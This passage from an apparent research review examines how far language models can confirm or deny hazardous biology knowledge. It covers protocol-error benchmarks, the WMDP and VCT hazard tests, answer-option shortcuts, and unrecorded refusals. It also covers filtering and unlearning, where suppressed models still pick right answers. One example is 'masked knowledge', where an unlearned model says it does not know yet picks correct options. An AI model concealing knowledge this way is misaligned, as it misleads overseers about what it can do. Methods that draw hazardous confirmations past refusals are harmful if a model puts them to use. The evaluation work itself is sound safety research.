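Asking about single steps may be more informative. At the published step-level rates, a verdict on one step carried about 0.09 bit of information from GPT-6 Luna and 0.25 bit from BioPRM. The protocols averaged between four and five steps, so an asker could collect several verdicts on each protocol. Their information would not simply add up, though, because a model that misunderstands the experiment may misjudge several steps for the same reason.

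Longer procedures give a model more chances to flag a sound step by mistake. The inputs in this study had at most seven steps, whereas a real protocol can have dozens. If GPT-6 Luna had an independent 8.4% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step, it would flag at least one step in 93% of flawless thirty-step protocols. BioPRM would do so in nearly 40%. The asker would then have to work out which flags to ignore, which takes some of the expertise she hoped to get from the checker.

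### Why stronger models may do better

The general models in this comparison were not the strongest available. GPT-6 Luna scored lowest of the three GPT-6 models on both of OpenAI's protocol tests, and the comparison left out GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The researchers also told the general models not to give reasoning, which suits a test of one-word answers but may have made them less accurate. So 0.08 bit is an estimate for one small model under these conditions, and the best models may reveal more.

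BioPRM's figure of 0.40 bit may be too high for ordinary use, because the checker trained on errors made in the same way as those in the test. The researchers kept identical experimental requests out of both sets but did not check whether protocols from the same source document appeared in both. They also did not test the checker on naturally occurring errors.

The labels are uncertain. Language models helped create the faulty versions and label the errors. People with biological expertise reviewed the protocols that the team collected itself, but the protocols from an existing dataset, SciRecipe, got no further manual review. A protocol counts as "sound" if nobody marked an error in it, and nobody repeated the experiments to see if they worked. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be real flaws that the reviewers missed.

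### Naming a problem and fixing it

A model that can tell what is wrong with a protocol may still be unable to fix it. Li and colleagues tested both abilities on 2,000 protocols, each with one planted error belonging to one of four types. A model had to name the type of error and write a corrected protocol. Two other models graded each correction, giving full credit for a complete fix and half credit for a partial one.

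| Planted error | GPT-5.6 Sol: type named (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol: repair score | Claude Opus 5: type named (%) | Claude Opus 5: repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missing step | 79.6 | 39.0 | 78.4 | 38.9 |
| A vague instruction | 48.2 | 26.8 | 47.4 | 25.3 |
| A wrong setting or material | 72.6 | 52.6 | 79.4 | 61.2 |
| Two steps that disagree | 48.4 | 55.3 | 54.4 | 56.2 |

Naming the type of error isn't quite the same as naming the faulty step, and guessing among the four types would score 25%. The two measures also use different scales, since a repair score of 50 could mean that half the repairs were perfect or that all were partly right. The pattern across error types is more informative than the gap between any two scores.

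Both models recognised missing steps about four times in five, but their repair scores were only 39. Vague instructions were the hardest to repair. If a recipe says "add some salt", for example, the model may notice that the amount is missing, but must then supply it from its own knowledge.

When two steps disagreed, scores for repairing the error matched or slightly exceeded scores for naming its type. The rest of the protocol often contains the information needed for the repair. If step 1 uses flour for one loaf and step 4 divides the dough among three tins, a model can make the steps agree without knowing much about baking.

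For restricted expertise, telling an asker that "step 3 is wrong" therefore helps her more with some errors than with others. If the rest of the procedure contains the information she needs to correct the error, she may be able to do so herself. Otherwise, she still has to find the right value or the missing step, and a model that refuses to suggest repairs is withholding something she needs.

Li and colleagues also built LabCompiler, a system that repairs protocols before turning them into instructions for people and laboratory machines. After each attempt, the system checks whether the repair has solved the problem without damaging the rest of the protocol, and tries again if it hasn't. On 400 of the protocols, this checking raised the average score for the quality of the final repair from 40.9 to 47.0. The gain was 10.4 points when steps contradicted each other but only 1.7 when a step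 was missing. This is consistent with the finding from models solving mathematics problems that a checker helps someone who can already produce a good answer some of the time. Because the scores measure only the final repair, they don't show how accurate each check was.

*BenchBench-Protocol* tests a broader kind of repair. Sivakumar and colleagues compared published protocols with the versions that scientists had adapted for their own experiments, and turned the differences into 149 questions. A good answer must account for how a change affects later steps. About a quarter of the questions mainly require the model to audit a plan, and about a fifth require it to troubleshoot a poor result.

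Nine models with internet access answered each question ten times. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available marks on average, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. The models did worse on questions that depended on practical experience or a sense of which approach an expert would prefer. The researchers chose difficult questions and had no human comparison group, so these scores don't show whether the models were better or worse than a working scientist.

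If a perfect judge had picked the best of Claude Opus 5's ten answers to each question, the model's score would have risen from 59.2% to 75.3%. Kimi K3's score would have risen from 45.7% to 62.8%.

The test also has the problem of an imperfect judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, which marked the answers. When Sivakumar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 re-mark 20 of the questions, every model's score rose, by 5.7 points on average. Claude Opus 5's own score rose the most, by 10.6 points.

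### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

A planted error usually has one location, one cause and one known correction. Real protocols can have several small faults, instructions that only their writer understands, or questionable choices that work in some laboratories but not others. A model that does well on planted errors may partly have learned to recognize deliberate changes.

The best evidence on how well models find the wrong step comes from 259 protocols with accidental mistakes. Li and colleagues took them from teams in iGEM, an international competition in which students design and build biological systems. Experts identified the error in each protocol and wrote a correction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the type of error less often in these protocols than in ones with planted errors (43.6% against 50.8%), but its repair score was slightly higher (39.5 against 35.9).

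Notes on planted errors also helped LabCompiler with real ones. One version stored notes from 400 planted errors and their corrections. These notes, which did not draw on any of the students' protocols, raised its accuracy at naming the type of real error from 54.4% to 76.8%, and its repair score from 45.8 to 55.5. This suggests that planted errors have much in common with real ones, at least once both are sorted into the same four types.

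The comparison is limited because the experts kept only protocols with one clear main error and a correction they could defend. This made marking possible but excluded the muddled cases, where real errors may differ most from planted ones. The two sets may also contain different proportions of each type, which could explain part of the difference in DeepSeek's scores.

The value of a verdict also depends heavily on the proportion of procedures that are faulty, as the example of the beginner with ten right procedures in a hundred shows. About half of the protocols in the *BioPRM* test were faulty, and all of the iGEM ones were. Nobody chose these proportions to match what people bring to a chatbot.

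Some mistakes don't appear in the written procedure, as when a baker follows a perfect recipe but kneads the dough badly. TroubleshootingBench includes errors of technique, but an expert who knows what went wrong describes each failure to the model. A beginner may not notice the detail that matters, and if she shows the model only the written procedure, the correct answer is that every step is fine.

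## What multiple-choice hazard questions measure

The protocol tests dealt with harmless biology. To estimate what a model knows about dangerous subjects, developers often use multiple-choice questions and cite the scores in their safety reports. Picking an option or marking a statement as true is the same task as answering a confirm-or-deny query, so the scores are better evidence of how well a model can check dangerous material than of whether it could write it.

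### Two widely used tests

The best-known public set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) spent more than $200,000 developing it and introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*. (They are a different team from the one that built LabCompiler.) Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The current set has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each question has four options, one of them correct.

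These are hazard proxy questions. They test knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but that the authors judged safe enough to ask about. It may be a precursor to the dangerous knowledge, closely related to it or one component of it. For example, if the recipe for a particular loaf were the secret, a proxy question might ask what gluten does.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It covers practical problems in virology laboratories and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the second version has 279 questions, of which 107 need no images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to pick out every true one, a format called multiple-response. Under exact-match scoring, a question counts as correct only if every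 statement is marked correctly.

Reflection AI makes open-weight models, which anyone can download. It compared its own model, Beam, with other open-weight models on the VCT, on two SecureBio tests in the same format, and on WMDP's chemistry questions:

| Test | Questions | Experts (%) | Beam (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text only | 107 | 21.1 | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
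| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33 | 48.5 | 59.3 |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | none given | 62.4 | 78.2 |

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 78% to 86% for four open-weight models on WMDP's biology questions. These models were not the strongest available, so the questions probably leave little room to distinguish good models from better ones.

The experts' scores look low, but time pressure was not the reason. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which used tests in this format, experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. On the pathogen and molecular biology tests, they answered only questions that matched their expertise. The table's figures for those two tests are scores that SecureBio says exceed the experts' median.

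Beam's VCT score is based on only 107 questions, so a different selection could raise or lower it by nine or ten points. That variation could explain Beam's gap to the best model, but not its lead over the experts.

### What each item asks

Like the baker's question about four rising times, a WMDP question has four options, so the answer carries at most two bits. If a model is right 86% of the time and its wrong choices are spread evenly over the other three options, each answer provides about 1.2 bits.

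A multiple-response question is a run of true/false checks. One about bread might contain these statements:

1. A cold kitchen calls for a longer first rise.
2. Salt speeds up the yeast.
3. Doubling the yeast shortens the rise.
4. Dough that has risen for too long can collapse in the oven.
5. Bread dough needs added sugar to rise.

The first, third and fourth are true. There are 32 ways to mark five statements, so a fully correct set of marks carries up to five bits. Someone who tosses a coin for each statement will get all five right about 3% of the time. With ten statements, there are 1,024 ways to mark them, and a fully correct set carries up to ten bits. The baker could ask a chat model about any of these statements separately to check whether it was true.

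### From whole items to single statements

The baker would care how often the model is right about a single statement, which an exact-match score doesn't show directly. If a model judges each of five statements correctly with probability a, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole item right with probability a⁵. Beam's 52% then implies that a is the fifth root of 0.52, or about 88%, and the experts' 21.1% implies about 73%. Meta puts the experts at 22% on an earlier version of the VCT, which would imply about 74%.

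The number of statements varies from question to question, and the implied accuracy rises with it:

| Statements per item | Whole item right by coin toss | Beam, per statement | Experts, per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 85% | 68% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 88% | 73% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 91% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 94% | 86% |

Exact-match scoring therefore makes differences larger. Beam leads the experts by 31 points on whole items but, with five statements per item, by only about 15 points on single statements. That is still a large difference, because Beam would misjudge about one statement in eight and the experts more than one in four.

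The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because someone who misunderstands an experiment will probably misjudge several statements about it. In an extreme case, a model might know every answer to some questions and guess at random on every statement in the rest. With five statements per question, it could score 52% by knowing half the questions, and it would judge only 75% of single statements correctly. By the same reasoning, the experts would judge 59% of single statements correctly. At the other extreme, each failed question might contain exactly one mistake, and Beam's accuracy on single statements would be 90%. Evaluators already have the marks for each statement and could resolve this uncertainty by publishing them.

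If half the statements are true and both kinds of error are equally common, a verdict that is right 88% of the time carries 0.46 bit of information, compared with 0.19 bit at 75% and 0.16 bit at the experts' 73%. For comparison, GPT-6 Luna's verdicts on whole laboratory protocols carried about 0.08 bit. The models and subjects differ, and a single statement written by an expert is also much more definite for a model to judge than a whole protocol.

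### Right answers without the question

A model can do well on a four-option test without knowing much about the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The likely reason, familiar to exam writers, is that a right answer often needs qualifications to make it strictly true, while a wrong one can be short. If three of the baker's options were "ten minutes", "twelve hours" and "two days", and the fourth was "about ninety minutes, or until the dough has roughly doubled in size", someone who had never baked would probably choose the fourth.

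O'Brien and colleagues then showed three language models the options without the questions. The models picked the right option 50% to 55% of the time. The most accurate, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported knowledge cutoff about three months before WMDP came out, so it is unlikely to have memorised the published answers.

All three models were right on 405 questions, or 32% of the set. If their successes had been unrelated, you would expect about 179, so they evidently relied on much the same clues. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions and kept the other 868. On these, the three models were right only 27% to 34% of the time without the question, which is close to chance. However, removing only questions that the models had answered correctly was bound to lower their scores.

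Removing the guessable questions lowered the score of an ordinary model that the team trained from 53% to 43%, which cut its lead over random guessing from 28 points to 18. The model scored 73% on the guessable questions alone.

An asker's own list would not contain such clues. A baker who doesn't know which of four rising times is right has no reason to describe the correct one at greater length. Any part of a WMDP score that comes from clues in the wording therefore won't carry over to her question, so the full-set score overstates how well the model would judge her options.

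As with WMDP, a model can answer some questions on popular general tests from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to do this, and it scored 39% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where guessing would score 10%. A language model wrote many of the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which may have made them easier to tell from the right answers.

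### Clues and knowledge

A test-taker who chooses the correct answer without seeing the question may still be using the knowledge that the question was meant to test. For example, an experienced baker who saw only the options "ten minutes, ninety minutes, twelve hours, two days" might guess that the question was about the first rise of a white loaf and choose ninety minutes.

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, present a toolkit that tries to separate the two cases:

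1. Three models see only the options. Each chooses an answer and guesses what the question was.
2. Another model compares the guessed question with the real one.
3. The toolkit reports a shortcut only if the models chose correctly but did not work out the question.

With GPT-5 as the judge, the toolkit's decisions about shortcuts agreed with human labels 82% of the time. Balepur and colleagues used it to audit twelve general benchmarks, but not WMDP, so the audit can't show how many of the 405 guessable questions had wording that revealed the answer and how many a knowledgeable model could have reconstructed.

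If many of the 405 questions were of the second kind, removing them also removed evidence of real knowledge, and a score on the remaining 868 would understate what the model knows. The two scores are best treated as a rough range, and that range describes only how models handle lists that experts wrote.

### Hiding the options

Cloze scoring also stops a model from comparing the options. The evaluator shows the model only the question and measures the probability the model assigns to the text of each possible answer. The most probable answer counts as its choice. Longer texts are less probable because they contain more words, so O'Brien and colleagues corrected for length. They could score 1,076 of WMDP's biology questions this way. The other 197 make no sense without the list of options, for example because one option is "both A and C".

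Cloze scoring no longer tests a confirm-or-deny query, because it measures how likely the model is to write "ninety minutes" without asking it whether ninety minutes is right. Gekhman and colleagues found that models can recognise right answers that they are unlikely to write. A model with a poor cloze score may therefore still be a useful checker.

Chandak and colleagues measured how closely several formats matched what a model could do without any options. They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model write its own answers to competition mathematics problems, and compared these results with its results in each format. They used a measure of agreement, Scott's π, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect:

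| Format | Agreement with written answers |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |
| Choosing from a full list | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately | 0.43 |

The model scored about 50% when it judged each option separately and 52% when it wrote answers. Chandak and colleagues credit the first format to the VCT. But agreement between the two formats was modest, so the model often succeeded on different problems in each. A developer who knew only the overall scores might assume that the model could confirm the same things it could write, and would often be wrong about individual questions.

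Models also score lower when they must write their answers instead of choosing from options, as the protocol tests showed. On the GPQA-Diamond science questions, Chandak and colleagues saw drops of more than 20%, and the best model they tested reached 60%.

These results are a serious objection to using multiple-choice tests to judge whether a model might write out something dangerous. They also suggest how much someone could gain by bringing a list of options for the model to confirm or deny. But part of the drop comes from clues in the test's wording, which that person's list would lack.

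### Refusals, recorded and unrecorded

Models seldom refuse these questions. Of the four models Meta tested, only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused any of WMDP's biology or chemistry questions. It refused 0.63% in biology (8 of 1,273) and 1.72% in chemistry (7 of 408). None of the four refused anything on the VCT. GPT-OSS-120B refused between 3% and 4% of questions on a private Meta test about laboratory work relevant to agents of concern.

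A low refusal rate on a benchmark doesn't show how a model would treat an ordinary user's request. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) found that, for two small models, answering a WMDP question correctly did not predict whether the model would refuse an open version of it.

Some evaluation methods can't detect a refusal. For its chemistry scores, Reflection AI read the probability that each model gave to the labels A, B, C and D and took the highest as the answer, much as Li and colleagues did in the original WMDP study. The models didn't write anything, so a model that would decline every one of these questions in conversation could still get a high score.

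This is a sensible way to measure what a model knows, especially if anyone can download its weights. It shows less about what would be released by a chat service, whose users normally see only the text of the reply.

On the VCT, the models wrote their answers. Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers without recording them separately, so Beam's 52% could understate its knowledge. Reflection AI measured refusals with a different SecureBio benchmark, on which Beam refused 65% of 398 high-risk requests and ten of the thirteen models refused 36% or fewer. That benchmark covers biological requests in general, so its results don't show how often the models would refuse to check a user's work.

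### What a high score supports

Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high WMDP score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Reflection AI makes the same point about its chemistry results. In its own tests, Beam ranked first of thirteen models on the human pathogen questions but eleventh on a computer-based task that involved designing DNA fragments. This is weak evidence that high scores don't guarantee practical ability, because the top five models on the questions were within one point of each other and the design task had only ten targets.

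But the caution is about writing a procedure. Someone who already has one needs the model only to tell good options from bad ones, which is the ability multiple-choice tests exercise. For confirm-or-deny queries, the format is therefore a reason for a developer to take a high score more seriously, not to dismiss it.

Several things still separate the test from the query:

- One of the four WMDP options is always right. The baker's list may leave out ninety minutes, and a model that is used to choosing the best of four may simply pick the least bad.
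- Experts chose the wrong options. A real asker's mistakes could be easier to spot, or they could be subtler.
- Each question isolates one point, whereas the right setting for one step of a procedure often depends on the others.
- The questions are proxies, so a model may know the neighbouring facts and not the dangerous ones.

While preparing WMDP, Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information and later used them as a private test. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, and their scores on both sets fell together after the researchers tried to remove the knowledge. This is some evidence that the public questions seem to work as a proxy for more sensitive knowledge, at least for two models from 2023 and questions from the same writers.

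### Why low scores need care

Li and colleagues think that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. That is reasonable if the evaluator read the option probabilities, because the model could not have refused. If the model had to write its answer, a low score could have several causes, including refusal. Either way, a model may hold knowledge that its answers don't reveal, which matters most when a developer has tried to remove that knowledge.

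A low score could mean that the model refused to answer, since many evaluators give refusals no credit. Reporting an upper limit on the score, as OpenAI does for its protocol tests, avoids this problem.

A low score could also come from the format. Reflection AI noticed that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, which made the scoring software treat clear answers as missing, so it removed the sign before marking. Meta used a language model to extract answers that two of its models had formatted incorrectly. A response that reaches the length limit before giving an answer also scores zero.

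A model with a low exact-match score can still be fairly good at checking single statements. Meta's Code World Model scored 78% on WMDP but only 24% on the VCT. Assuming five statements per item and independent mistakes, it would have judged about 75% of single statements correctly, slightly better than the experts.

Middling scores on four-option tests can mislead in the other direction. A score of 46% on WMDP's biology questions may reflect a fair amount of knowledge, or no knowledge and a tendency to pick long answers.

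### The case for the format

The usual defence of multiple choice is that it takes little computation, is objective and gives comparable scores. Li and colleagues chose four options so that other researchers could measure hazardous knowledge automatically. Scoring only requires reading four probabilities, with no written answer to mark. This avoids a problem Sivakumar and colleagues found with open answers, whose scores can depend on the marker.

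Chandak and colleagues want researchers to move to written answers, but they accept that multiple choice reliably measures what it claims to measure, which is how well a model does on multiple-choice tests. They also say that language models have only recently become good enough to mark written answers against a reference. Because a model might learn to produce answers that the marking model favours, they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside the written-answer scores.

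Cost is now a weaker argument for multiple-choice tests. Chandak and colleagues found that when models reason in writing before they choose, they write more for a multiple-choice question than for an open one, often because they work out an answer first and then go through the options. Testing 17 models with open questions cost no more overall than testing them with multiple-choice questions, even including the marking.

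Scores are also comparable only if the evaluators used the same method. Meta's chemistry scores come from written answers and Reflection AI's from probabilities, so a difference of a few points between them means little. The two also used different versions of VCT. Meta used 101 text-only questions from an earlier version, and Reflection AI used 107 from the second.

Multiple-choice questions also resemble the confirm-or-deny queries being measured, an advantage their defenders don't usually mention. Evaluators could make the format even more informative with small changes, by reporting how often a model accepts false statements and how often it rejects true ones, and by adding questions with no correct option.

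### When the answer key confirms facts

A four-option question with a marked answer confirms one statement and rejects three. Publishing a hazard test with its key therefore answers a long series of confirm-or-deny queries for everyone. These answers also carry more authority than a chatbot's because experts checked them. Carelessly publishing an answer key could cause the kind of disclosure that the US "no comment" rule is meant to prevent.

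WMDP published its questions and answers after screening them. It immediately excluded questions that domain experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then reviewed every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. Outside lawyers helped check that publication complied with US export controls, which restrict the release of some technical information. The 122 sensitive biology questions stayed private.

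The VCT's developers relied more on secrecy. They left out explicitly hazardous material and also kept the test private. Meta lists it among its private evaluations of knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Because the test is private, its questions can come closer to practical laboratory problems without the answer key becoming a public reference.

Published questions can end up in training data, and Balepur and colleagues found that models tend to score higher on questions that appear online. A model that had memorised WMDP's answer key could confirm those facts to anyone who asked, but its score would overstate how well it could judge anything else.

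A private test avoids most of that risk but is harder to audit. O'Brien and colleagues had WMDP's questions and answers, so they could discover that the longest option was often right. Only the VCT's developers or a company with access to the test could do a similar check on it.

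## Tests on models whose hazardous knowledge was removed

A developer can try to ensure that a model has no hazardous knowledge, instead of training it to refuse. The two main approaches are filtering, which leaves hazardous text out of the training data, and unlearning, which suppresses knowledge the model has already learned. Researchers usually test both by asking the model questions about the hazardous subject. But a model that fails to produce an answer could still be able to judge one that somebody else supplies.

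### Leaving the text out

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on hazard-proxy biology. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of the resulting 6,178 terms.
2. A small classifier read the flagged documents and removed only those it judged to be hazard-proxy text.

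The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8% to 9% of the total. On a labelled test set, the list flagged 98% of the hazard-proxy documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP's biology questions using ordinary multiple choice, with the 868 questions left after their audit, and cloze scoring, which never shows the model the options side by side. Guessing would score 25% in either format.

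| Filter in main training | Filter in final training stage | Multiple choice (%) | Cloze (%) | MMLU, general knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 |

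Under cloze scoring, all four filtered models fell to about chance. On multiple choice, they stayed 9 to 12 points above chance, too large a gap to be luck with 868 questions. Filtering had removed all of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing under cloze scoring, but only a third to a half of it on multiple choice.

### Recognition or elimination

The filtered models may still recognise some right answers that they can't write. The word list missed about 2% of hazard-proxy documents in testing, and the classifier may have let more through. Davidson and colleagues found that models need less exposure to a fact to verify it than to produce it, so a few missed documents could be enough for a model to recognise an answer.

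Alternatively, the models may know nothing about the restricted subject and choose by comparing the options. Someone who has never read a bread recipe but knows that yeast is alive could rule out an option that mixes it with boiling water. The wording of the options can also reveal the answer.

Several results suggest that the filtered models earn at least part of their score by comparing the answer options. On the 405 questions that other models had guessed correctly from the options alone, the filtered models still scored 49% to 57%, against 73% for the unfiltered model. When O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology to the training data, the filtered models' scores often rose, although false text shouldn't teach a model correct facts. The researchers suspect that it made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

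Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found a similar effect with invented facts. They trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on multiple-choice questions about fictitious authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on held-out questions, which the team says were about different people. The model couldn't have known those answers, so it must have learned something about how the questions were written.

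Lack of practice with multiple choice doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores. When O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 100,000 other multiple-choice questions, both improved by about two points, so the gap remained.

A yes/no test could help separate the two explanations. A model shown one candidate at a time, half of them false, couldn't compare options, so any remaining ability to tell true from false would have to come from recognition or general science. O'Brien and colleagues did not report such a test. The distinction matters because the model's knowledge of general biology would help an asker rule out bad candidates on her own list, but its skill at spotting clues in exam wording would not.

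### Suppressing what a model has learned

Unlearning starts with a finished model and two collections of text, a forget set and a retain set. Further training then minimises a combined loss:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is low when the model no longer behaves as it used to on the forget set, and the retain loss is low when it still works normally on everything else. The number λ sets the balance between them. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, sort twelve methods into three families according to what the forget loss rewards:

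- Moving the model's predictions away from those of the original model. Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is a common example.
- Disrupting the model's internal activity when it reads text from the forget set. A method called RMU pushes this activity towards a random pattern.
- Training the model to reply "I don't know" or to refuse.

Circuit breaking belongs to the second family. It trains small additions to the network so that hazardous text produces internal activity unrelated (mathematically, at right angles) to what it used to produce, while the network processes harmless text as before.

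O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their unfiltered model and compared the result with the filtered models. The circuit-broken model scored lower than the filtered models on multiple choice, which is what a developer wants, but the filtered models scored slightly lower under cloze scoring. This fits the idea that filtered models were comparing options. A filtered model processes the question and all four options normally, whereas circuit breaking interferes with processing any text on the subject.

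### When the facts are in the prompt

The difference was clearer in an open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts of papers on hazard-proxy biology. Non-experts were meant to find the questions hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models being tested answered them both ways.

When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model, so they could use the facts they lacked once these were supplied. Models with circuit breaking, alone or combined with filtering, tended to fail even when the prompt contained the answer.

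O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little by searching for information that a person could look up directly. This point is less reassuring for confirm-or-deny queries, because the asker already has the text and wants to know whether to trust it.

A model can check parts of a procedure it is given without having been trained on the field. Suppose a model's training data had contained nothing about bread. It could still notice two steps that contradict each other, or use general science to identify that boiling water would kill live yeast. If a baker pasted in a trusted recipe beside her own, it could find the differences. It would have much more trouble telling whether ninety minutes was right for the first rise, because it could not work that out from her recipe or general science.

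The open-book result doesn't show how well filtered models would find errors in a procedure. That is harder than finding an answer stated in an abstract, because the errors aren't marked. Even BioPRM, the specialised protocol checker, did worst on errors it could find only by comparing steps.

O'Brien and colleagues see a possible benefit in this behaviour when people use a model through a company's service. The company could filter the training data and give only trusted users access to a database of the missing facts. This resembles Wybitul's proposal to tie access to credentials, except that the company would control the reference material instead of the model's answers. Users could still paste in their own material.

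### Equal scores, different damage

Fan and colleagues tested all twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They scored multiple-choice answers and had the models write their own answers, which another model compared with the correct ones.

NPO and RMU looked almost equally successful on multiple choice, reducing the model's accuracy to 28% and 27%, but they differed more on written answers. The original model's written responses included the correct answer 70% of the time, compared with 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO.

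NPO's lower score doesn't mean that it removed knowledge more precisely, because it also damaged the model's general abilities. The model often produced strings of repeated fragments instead of sentences, and it scored only 46% on MMLU, against 60% for the RMU version. NPO made all four option letters similarly improbable, while RMU left the model's output probabilities closer to the original and mainly changed which option ranked highest. An NPO model may therefore be poor at checking hazardous procedures simply because of this general damage.

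RMU's 16% is also hard to interpret. In the one example Fan and colleagues publish, the question includes the four options, and the original model's written answer begins with the letter of the correct one. If all the questions looked like this, a model that copied an option at random would score 25%. The test may therefore have again measured how well the model chooses among given options, this time through written answers.

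### Scoring the letter or the text

The scoring method can reverse the result of a multiple-choice test. Feng and colleagues compared letter scoring, which takes the model's most probable letter among A, B, C and D as its answer, with text scoring, which uses the words of the answer. Cloze scoring is one kind of text scoring, and another checks what the model writes.

They applied both methods to an unlearned model after an attempt to restore its knowledge. The model scored 53.9% on WMDP's biology questions when judged by letter and 26.3% when judged by the text of its answers. The first score suggests that most of the knowledge had returned, while the second suggests that almost none had.

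Feng and colleagues consider the result inconclusive, partly because an attempt to recover knowledge can supply information the model didn't have. They warn that the letter score may overstate what the model knows. But choosing from an asker's list is much closer to the letter test than to the text or cloze tests, so a low score on either of those is weak evidence that a model can't act as a checker.

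In another experiment, the team measured how easily they could get the original and unlearned models to give correct answers. Unlearning made only a small difference when the correct letter had to be more probable than the other three, but a large difference when it had to be the most probable of all possible outputs. When the models had to write the answer, RMU made correct answers harder to get in biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to make them easier to get. The ability to rank four options, which matters most for confirm-or-deny queries, changed least.

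### Models that say they don't know

A model trained to say "I don't know" may still be able to choose the right answer. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined nine unlearning methods, including one called IDK+AP. A model trained with IDK+AP often declined open questions about the forget set but kept much of its accuracy on multiple choice. The paper calls this "masked knowledge". In the baker's case, the model would say it didn't know how long dough should rise, then pick ninety minutes from her list.

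Gu and colleagues also tested whether refusals last by asking a follow-up question after each one and counting only the cases in which the model refused both times. A model that refused 80% of questions, but refused again on only half of those, would score 40%.

The researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions, and some models from the NPO family chose it often. These models were responding to the option's position rather than admitting ignorance. They kept choosing it when the researchers replaced its text with "I like the weather in California", but when the researchers shuffled the options, the models chose the added one only about as often as chance would predict.

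### Four formats on one unlearned model

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) directly compares question formats, using harmless claims from scientific papers. One claim was that training a language tool on English job titles makes it worse with titles in other languages. The team wrote pairs of questions about each claim in four formats and divided the pairs between two sets. They trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, to forget the answers in the first set, then tested it on both sets.

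These are the error rates for the unlearning method that had the largest effect on the first set of computer science questions:

| Format | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 15% (21 of 138) | 7% (9 of 138) |
| True or false | 67% (68 of 101) | 0% (0 of 101) |
| Fill in the blank | 39% (49 of 127) | 17% (22 of 127) |
| Judge an assertion and a reason for it | 51% (86 of 170) | 18% (30 of 170) |

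The model still chose the right option 85% of the time on the questions it had been trained to forget, and it scored even higher on the other set. Paul and colleagues therefore conclude that unlearning mostly suppressed particular wordings and did not remove the underlying claims.

The 67% on true-or-false questions, where unlearning seems to have worked best, is misleading. In the published examples, the statements in the first set are true and their partners in the second are false. If that holds throughout, the model had mostly learned to answer "false", but it still accepted a third of the true statements and none of the false ones, so every "true" it gave was correct. If half of an asker's candidate statements were true, each reply would carry about 0.19 bit of information, more than twice as much as GPT-6 Luna's verdicts on laboratory protocols.

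When the team unlearned the second set instead, the bias reversed. Under the same assumption, the model accepted 99% of true statements and about half of false ones, so each reply would carry about 0.28 bit of information.

None of the four formats really tests whether the model can produce an answer, since even the published fill-in-the-blank questions offer two phrases to choose from. Paul and colleagues therefore ran a small additional test with 50 open questions. Unlearning made the correct answers less probable, raising their average negative log-likelihood (which is higher for less probable text) from 1.39 to 2.59. If these are averages per token, the typical probability of each token fell from about 25% to 8%. The team didn't report how often the model wrote a correct answer, so the study can't show whether unlearning reduced the model's ability to produce answers more than its ability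 to judge them.

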